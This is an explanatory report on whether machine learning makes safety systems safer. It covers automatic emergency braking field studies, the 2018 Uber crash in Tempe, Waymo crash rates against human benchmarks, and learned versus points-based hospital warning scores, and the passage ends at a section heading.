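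Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and another car 20 metres ahead is travelling at 5 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. With a threshold of 1.4 seconds, the system does not brake until the gap has shrunk to 14 metres. If it then brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by another 10² / (2 × 7) = 7.1 metres before the speeds match, so the cars do not collide.

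With the same threshold, the system brakes slightly too late when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s. It starts braking 28 metres away, but the car needs 28.6 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 10 km/h. A longer threshold would prevent this crash, but it would also make the system brake more often when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle.

Radar can measure distance and closing speed without machine learning. Carmakers have generally used learned components, mainly neural networks, to recognize vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and kept hand-written rules for the braking threshold. They publish few details, so it is hard to tell which models changed and when.

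### What crash records show

The largest field studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The non-profit MITRE runs the partnership. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states and estimated that automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes by 49 percent.

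The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they compared how often cars hit another vehicle with how often they were hit from behind, which should depend little on whether the car has AEB. Cars with AEB hit another vehicle 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, a raw reduction of 58 percent. Adjusting for differences such as driver age, weather and model year lowered the estimate to 49 percent.

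A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), breaks the reduction down by severity and model year.

| Rear-end crashes | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 | All model years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.5% | 51.6% | 49.1% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 49.1% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 36.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% |

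Of every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen without AEB, about 54 would still happen with the older systems and 48 with the newer ones. The improvement for all crashes is statistically significant, but the improvement for fatal and serious crashes could be due to chance. PARTS suggests that AEB prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes because they often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers.

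Other studies give similar figures. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports 57 percent fewer injury crashes for General Motors vehicles from 2020 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes for pickup trucks with AEB, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

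The benefit for pedestrians is much smaller. PARTS found that systems designed to brake for pedestrians reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent.

A US safety standard would make both kinds of braking compulsory on all new light vehicles. NHTSA issued the standard and amended it six months later in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has asked a federal court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left it unclear whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect. NHTSA has also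 postponed adding pedestrian braking to its safety ratings until the 2027 model year (Shepardson, Reuters, 2025).

### Whether learning explains the improvement

The crash studies compare cars with and without AEB. They are strong evidence that a hybrid system makes human drivers safer, but they do not compare learned recognition with hand-written recognition.

The improvement between model years doesn't show whether machine learning made AEB safer either, because several things changed at once. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, a summary of the injury study, mentions "refinements in sensors, algorithms, and integration" without separating their effects. Carmakers may also have changed the braking thresholds. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers would need to compare cars with the same sensors, brakes and thresholds but different recognition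 software. The PARTS data record only whether a car had AEB when it left the factory, not whether the driver had switched it off.

Some of the differences between cars have little to do with recognition. PARTS found that AEB was about 4 percent more effective for every 1,000-pound reduction in vehicle weight, and less effective for older drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that on dry roads, 20.6 percent of the cars that ran into another vehicle had AEB, compared with 38.2 percent of the cars that were hit from behind. On ice or frost, the figures were 30.5 and 36.0 percent, a much smaller gap. Poor grip, obscured sensors and regional differences in how many cars have AEB could all contribute.

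Other results do suggest that recognition limits how well AEB works. AEB was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck, which may be harder for a system trained mostly on cars to recognise, although the samples were small. Braking for pedestrians probably depends more on learned recognition than braking for cars does, and it has the smallest measured benefit. But hand-written rules would hardly recognise pedestrians any better.

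### Braking for nothing

AEB can also brake when there is no danger, and a driver following closely may then hit the car from behind. In 2022, NHTSA opened investigations into complaints that some Tesla and Honda models had braked with nothing in the way. Complaints are not enough to calculate the rate of false braking, because many drivers never report it and the number of kilometres driven is unknown.

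False braking could also distort the PARTS estimates. If cars with AEB brake abruptly more often, other vehicles may hit them from behind more often. Under the PARTS method, those extra crashes would raise the estimate of how far the cars had driven, which would make AEB look more effective than it is. The size of this effect is unknown.

A designer can reduce false braking by making the system wait for confirmation. Uber's engineers did this in their test cars.

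### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself along a road in Tempe, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last column is v²/(2d), calculated from the recorded speeds and distances without allowing for any delay in the brakes.

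| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating | 2.8 to 3.8 |
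| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late |

The radar first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her. The car did not brake for her because the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

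### Why the software did not expect her to cross

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

Whenever an object's classification changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose a person is 5.6 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. Two positions recorded a second apart are enough to calculate that the person will reach the path in four seconds, even if the software misclassifies the person as a bicycle or a vehicle.

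The system also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from a pedestrian's movement that they would cross, but only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

### The one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If a crash was still avoidable afterwards, the car braked up to its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

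Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms and unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false braking.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the Tempe collision. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s. To avoid the collision, the software needed to predict the woman's path earlier.

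### The braking system that Uber disabled

The Volvo had its own AEB system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's software disabled it whenever the car drove itself. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The system detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, it avoided the collision by slowing the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

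The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian system was designed to work. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the collision on a test track with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber's car detected the woman from more than twice as far away as Volvo's system did in the simulation. Uber's sensors therefore gave enough warning, but its software did not use it well.

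### The operator and the company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to avoid the collision.

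The operator was effectively a human guard for the automated system. People are poor at this task, and the NTSB cites research showing that they miss more failures when failures are rare. The operator is therefore likely to become less reliable as the software improves.

Uber had made this worse five months earlier by cutting the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision to its inadequate safety culture. Arizona's insufficient oversight and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, were also listed as contributing factors.

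Uber also knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. It trained operators to expect this, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but its path-prediction software did not specifically account for such pedestrians.

### What failed

The classifier never identified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB does not describe how the classifier worked, but such classifiers are normally trained on data. The hand-written rules also failed, because they discarded earlier positions that would have shown her movement. The system could probably have predicted that she would cross if either the classifier had consistently identified her correctly or the rules had kept those positions.

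The main failure was therefore in the assumptions connecting the two parts. The path-prediction rules depended on stable labels, which the classifier did not provide. The emergency rules depended on an operator who would react within a second, although Uber did little to ensure operators watched the road. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this was a system failure as well as a component failure.

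Uber later addressed these assumptions by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and stop delaying emergency braking. Uber also kept Volvo's AEB switched on and put a second operator back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the collision with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. The newer software also classified her correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from better rules.

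Engineers could have found the problem before the crash with a simple test of the path-prediction rules on an object that moved steadily across the road while its label kept changing. Testing the classifier alone would have revealed the wrong labels, but not that the system discarded its record of the object's movement each time the label changed.

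## Robotaxi crash records on public roads

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars now drive millions of miles a week with no operator on board. Their crash record therefore measures the automated system much more directly than that of Uber's test car in Tempe, which had an operator. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the same cities, but the comparison does not show how much of that advantage comes from machine learning.

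### What is learned in a Waymo car

Learned components handle both perception and planning in Waymo's cars, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can signal that the car should turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is physically clear. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

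Earlier research at Waymo helps explain why the planner does more than copy human drivers. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that imitating 30 million examples of human driving was not enough to handle complex situations. They added artificial examples of the car colliding or leaving the road, and penalised those outcomes in training. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports over 38 percent fewer failures in the hardest test scenarios after adding reinforcement learning to imitation. Both papers compare learning methods with each other rather than with hand-written rules.

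Programmers used to decide how the software would describe each object, for example by recording a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal. Training now determines much of this. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". The software also still produces an ordinary list of objects, so engineers can test perception separately from planning.

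The clearest remaining rules are in a separate layer of software in the car, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based" too, so learned components apparently help judge whether a path breaks the limits. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the share of dangerous paths the layer catches or how often it intervenes wrongly, so outsiders cannot calculate how much safety it adds.

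Waymo's cars also use detailed maps and can ask remote staff for help. Because the design is a hybrid, the crash record reflects the performance of the whole service.

### The insurance institute's study

The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It excludes motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

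| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Over half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where the human rate is highest, but this barely affects the result. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each area gives 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67 percent lower.

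Austin is the exception, but Waymo had only two crashes there, so its true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark.

The largest difference was in rear-end crashes. In those involving two vehicles, Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, whereas human drivers would have done so about 22 times over the same distance. Other vehicles hit a Waymo car from behind 13 times, 40 percent below the human rate, although that difference could be due to chance. If Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, they would probably be hit from behind more often than human drivers are, but there is no sign of that here.

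### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta and the four areas in the IIHS study. According to results Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

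The percentages correspond to about 182 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,023, and about 3 serious ones where it predicts 58. The reduction varies greatly by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

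Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and the IIHS figures suggest that in most of them another driver hit the Waymo car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all American operators of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

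### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, and keep only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. They then count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

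The researchers raise the human rate of injury crashes to account for those that people do not report to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. Both adjustments make Waymo look better, so it is worth checking how much the result depends on them.

### Crashes that people do not report

Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the reported human rate by 0.68. This national estimate may be wrong for individual cities. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 percent lower than the benchmark instead of 82 percent. The figures for serious injuries and airbags do not include this correction.

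Companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact between an automated vehicle and something else, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. So Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, they settled the case by discussion. They counted every "maybe" as a yes.

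This left 64 of the 372 crashes in the sample that involved a driverless Waymo car. The judgement matters because counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would still be below the human rate unless the researchers had wrongly excluded at least 139 of the other 308 crashes.

The NHTSA reports allow a partial check of which crashes the researchers judged too minor to report. Across all companies, the reports record police involvement in 16 percent of those crashes. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes were counted, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 percent below the human rate.

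The companies write the descriptions themselves, which is a further weakness. Jang repeated the exercise with a language model and compared its labels with other fields in the same reports. Of the crashes where the report named a police agency, the model classed 46 percent as not reportable because the description did not mention the police. Airbag deployments leave less room for judgement, and Waymo's figures show 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

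### Different roads, drivers and cars

The choice of roads affects the benchmark more than under-reporting does. The IIHS figures for San Francisco cover the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the denser city itself. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of roads.

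Comparing Waymo's rate of injury crashes with the IIHS human rates is deliberately harsh on Waymo. The human rates include neither adjustment, while Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people may not have reported to the police.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Reduction with Waymo's benchmark | Reduction with the IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 71% | 58% |
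| San Francisco | 0.67 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 65% | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 84% | 63% |

The years differ, so the last column is approximate. Waymo's cars have about half as many injury crashes as human drivers, even in a comparison that favours the humans. The true reduction is probably larger, but the 90 percent figure for San Francisco depends heavily on how Waymo adjusts for streets.

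Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day. The human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a lower crash rate does not show that Waymo's cars drive better than an attentive person. Many of the human drivers also have old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, so vehicle age does not seem to explain much of the difference.

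Empty cars explain part of Waymo's lower injury rate. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty. Jang found an injury in 28 percent of the driverless crashes studied, 44 percent of those where the car had passengers, and 66 percent of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion (44/28), it would be just over 1 per million miles, about 72 percent below Waymo's benchmark. Having fewer people in cars benefits public safety, but it has nothing to do with how well the software drives.

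### Who collects the numbers

Waymo employees developed the main method and published it in a journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The company also releases the list of crashes and the miles driven in each area, so outsiders can redo the calculation. Teoh and colleagues coded the crashes themselves, built their own benchmark, and also found a large reduction.

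Both comparisons rely on Waymo for the mileage, because federal rules do not require companies to report it. Waymo would have to have overstated its miles by a factor of three in the IIHS comparison, and more than five in its own, for its true crash rate to equal that of human drivers, which seems very unlikely. Selective crash descriptions are a more realistic concern, but they matter less for injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must report in separate fields.

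### Dangerous driving without a crash

A crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that harms nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district listed 19 occasions in the 2025–26 school year when a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

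The comparisons above would count any of those 19 events only if it led to a collision. The events also have no human benchmark, so these figures don't show whether Waymo's cars passed stopped buses more or less often than people do. But a car that does so may eventually hit a child, and a low injury rate over the past year is little reassurance that it won't.

The cars broke the rule even though it is easy to write. Public accounts do not show whether the software failed to recognise the buses, misjudged whether they were loading, or chose the wrong response. Failing to recognise the buses would be a perception failure, and a hand-written planner would probably have made the same mistake.

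Cars that stop unexpectedly and block traffic raise a similar problem. Waymo's crash figures and the human benchmark both include crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped car, but neither includes a delay to an ambulance.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are too rare for the methods above. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is then e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that a fleet is safer than human drivers, this probability has to be no more than 5 percent at the human rate:

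miles needed = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

The American average in 2013 was roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Waymo's 271 million miles come close, but this calculation applies only if the fleet has had no deaths.

*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a crash in August 2026 in which an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car. The Waymo car had detected him from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 to 5 mph before he hit its side. He later died, and police said nobody was at fault. The crash still belongs in the count of fatal Waymo crashes, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

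With one fatal crash, the fleet needs enough miles that a human-level rate would produce one or no fatal crashes only 5 percent of the time. Solving e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.05, where r is the human rate of fatal crashes per mile and n is the number of miles, gives rn = 4.74, compared with 3.0 for no fatal crashes. Each further fatal crash raises the required mileage again.

The human rate of 1.09 counts deaths, but a fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. These counts differ because a two-car collision that kills one person involves two vehicles. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is a better match for the streets where Waymo operates, and using it roughly halves the miles needed.

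| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, unless some are missing because Waymo could not obtain the police report. The figures exclude the Dallas crash, which happened later and outside the five areas. Compared with the higher human rate, 271 million miles are enough to show an improvement if Waymo had one fatal crash, but not if it had two. Compared with the lower rate, they are too few even if it had none. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

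The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, and it would be surprising if a fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes had as many deaths as human drivers. This could in principle happen if the software had a rare fault that was usually fatal.

### When the software changes

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Applied strictly, the formula would require counting each version's miles separately. At an assumed 5 million miles a week, a version would need to run unchanged for 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo would almost certainly replace it before then.

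Waymo combines the miles from all versions of its driving system, and likens this to studies of automatic braking, which usually combine different carmakers' systems. This is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road, because an update can introduce a new fault. Waymo relies on simulation and a formal safety review before each release to prevent this.

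Injury crashes are common enough that they can reveal a bad update quickly. At the benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles, 0.8 million miles without one would be enough to show that a new version is safer than human drivers, and the fleet drives that far in a day or two. But a new fault that kills someone once in 50 million miles could easily go unnoticed for months.

### Closer comparisons of learning and rules

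Every figure so far compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. A robotaxi with the same lidar, maps and cautious speed but a hand-written planner might also have fewer crashes than people do, since it would avoid those caused by drinking or phone use. The record shows that a system with learned perception and a learned planner can be safer than the average driver, but not that a rule-based planner would have done worse. Simulated comparisons of planners cannot settle that question for real roads either.

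Tesla switched more directly from rules to learning. Around 2024, it replaced its hand-written driving code with a network trained to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Understanding AI quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the older approach was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

Crash rates before and after the switch would be hard to interpret. Tesla's customers had to supervise both versions and take over when necessary, so the rates would measure the driver and the software together. If the new version made twice as many dangerous mistakes and drivers corrected them all, the crash rate would not change. If it made fewer, drivers might pay less attention, as the operator did in Tempe. Drivers also choose when to turn the system on, and may use a better version on harder roads. The older software already used neural networks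 to recognise objects, so the comparison would mostly concern planning.

Data from Tesla's driverless taxis would avoid the problem of supervision, but researchers lack the taxis' mileage and a consistent count of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues limited their comparison to Waymo because other operators of driverless cars released little or no mileage data.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares the two companies' early driverless operation in San Francisco and finds a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. The samples are small, about 750,000 miles for Cruise and about one million for Waymo, and the comparison does not separate the effects of software, sensors,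 streets and operating hours. It is reasonable evidence that one driverless fleet can be much less safe than another, but it does not show whether the difference was due to how much each company relied on machine learning.

An operator could test this directly by randomly assigning a learned planner to some cars and a rule-based one to others, with the same sensors, perception and guard in every car. A standard sample-size calculation, using Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles as the baseline, suggests that each group would need to drive about 35 million miles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. Detecting a 25 percent increase would take about 420 million miles per group.

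## Hospital alarms for patients who are getting worse

Researchers have compared learned and hand-written designs more directly in hospitals than on public roads. Staff on an ordinary ward regularly measure each patient's vital signs, and a warning score turns the readings into a number. If the number is high enough, staff call a doctor or a rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the bedside. Some scores use a points table that a nurse can total on paper, and others are trained models with dozens of inputs. Because hospitals keep the readings, researchers can calculate every score for the same patients and check which ones gave warning before a patient died or went to intensive care.

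### Scoring a patient by hand

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, is rule-based. It gives each of seven measurements up to 3 points, depending on how far the reading is from normal, and adds the points for a total of up to 20. This example applies the ranges listed in *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* (Lashen, St John and colleagues, 2023) to an invented patient.

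| Measurement | Range that scores 0 | Patient's reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 108 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 51–90 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.1–38.0°C | 38.3°C | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A score of 5 means moderate risk and a score of 7 means high risk, which calls for an emergency response. This patient scores 7 although no single reading is extreme. The total would be 6 if the heart rate were 110 instead of 112.

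Anyone can check this sum, but the method is crude. A heart rate of 112 adds two points whatever the other readings are. NEWS also uses only current readings, so a patient whose heart rate has been 112 all week gets the same points for it as one whose heart rate rose from 70 to 112 in the past hour. A later version, NEWS2, changes the oxygen ranges for patients with a particular kind of respiratory failure. The older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) also uses a points table, but it doesn't count whether a patient is receiving extra oxygen.

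### What eCART and the Epic index take in

eCART is a learned score. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe the current version, which has 97 inputs. They include vital signs, blood tests, age, nurses' assessments and trends over time. The output is a number from 0 to 100 that rises with the chance that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

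eCARTv5 consists of boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's breathing rate has passed 24 and whether the blood pressure has fallen below 95. Each combination of answers raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a tree can treat a fast heartbeat as more worrying when blood pressure is also falling. Training builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Churpek and colleagues trained the model on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois.

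The Epic Deterioration Index comes with Epic's electronic records system. Epic's software covered 48 percent of American acute-care beds in 2022. The index calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and updates it every 15 minutes. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic has not published the model's structure, parameters or training procedure.

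### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of them (4.6 percent), the patient died on a ward or was moved from one to intensive care. The researchers set each score's high-risk threshold to match the specificity of a National Early Warning Score (NEWS) of 7, so that each would raise a false alarm on about the same share of readings that weren't followed by either outcome.

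| Score | Design | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 | 42.5% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 30.5% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 31.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Statistical, commercial | 0.828 | 27.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | Learned | 0.808 | 24.2% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
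| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 27.6% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

(The paper's abstract gives NEWS an AUROC of 0.831, but the detailed results assign that figure to NEWS2.)

One learned score clearly did better than NEWS, and another did worse. At the high-risk threshold, the Epic index did worse even than MEWS, although its AUROC was 0.05 higher. A hospital choosing between those two by AUROC would have picked the one that detected fewer of the patients who were getting worse, and a larger share of its alarms would have been false.

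The median warning times exaggerate how much earlier some tools warn than others, because Edelson and colleagues counted a missed patient as zero hours of warning. Over a whole hospital stay, the Epic index missed 46 percent of the patients who deteriorated and eCART missed 24 percent. The Rothman Index missed more than half, so its median warning time was zero, no matter how early it flagged the rest. Much of eCART's ten-hour lead over the Epic index therefore comes from flagging more patients rather than flagging the same patients sooner.

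The effect on workload is clearer at the lower, moderate-risk threshold. A NEWS score of 5 would have flagged 115,301 stays and caught 14,055 of the deteriorating patients. eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer stays while catching only 66 fewer of these patients. However, eCART's median warning time was 22 hours, compared with 31 for NEWS.

### Why one learned score won and another lost

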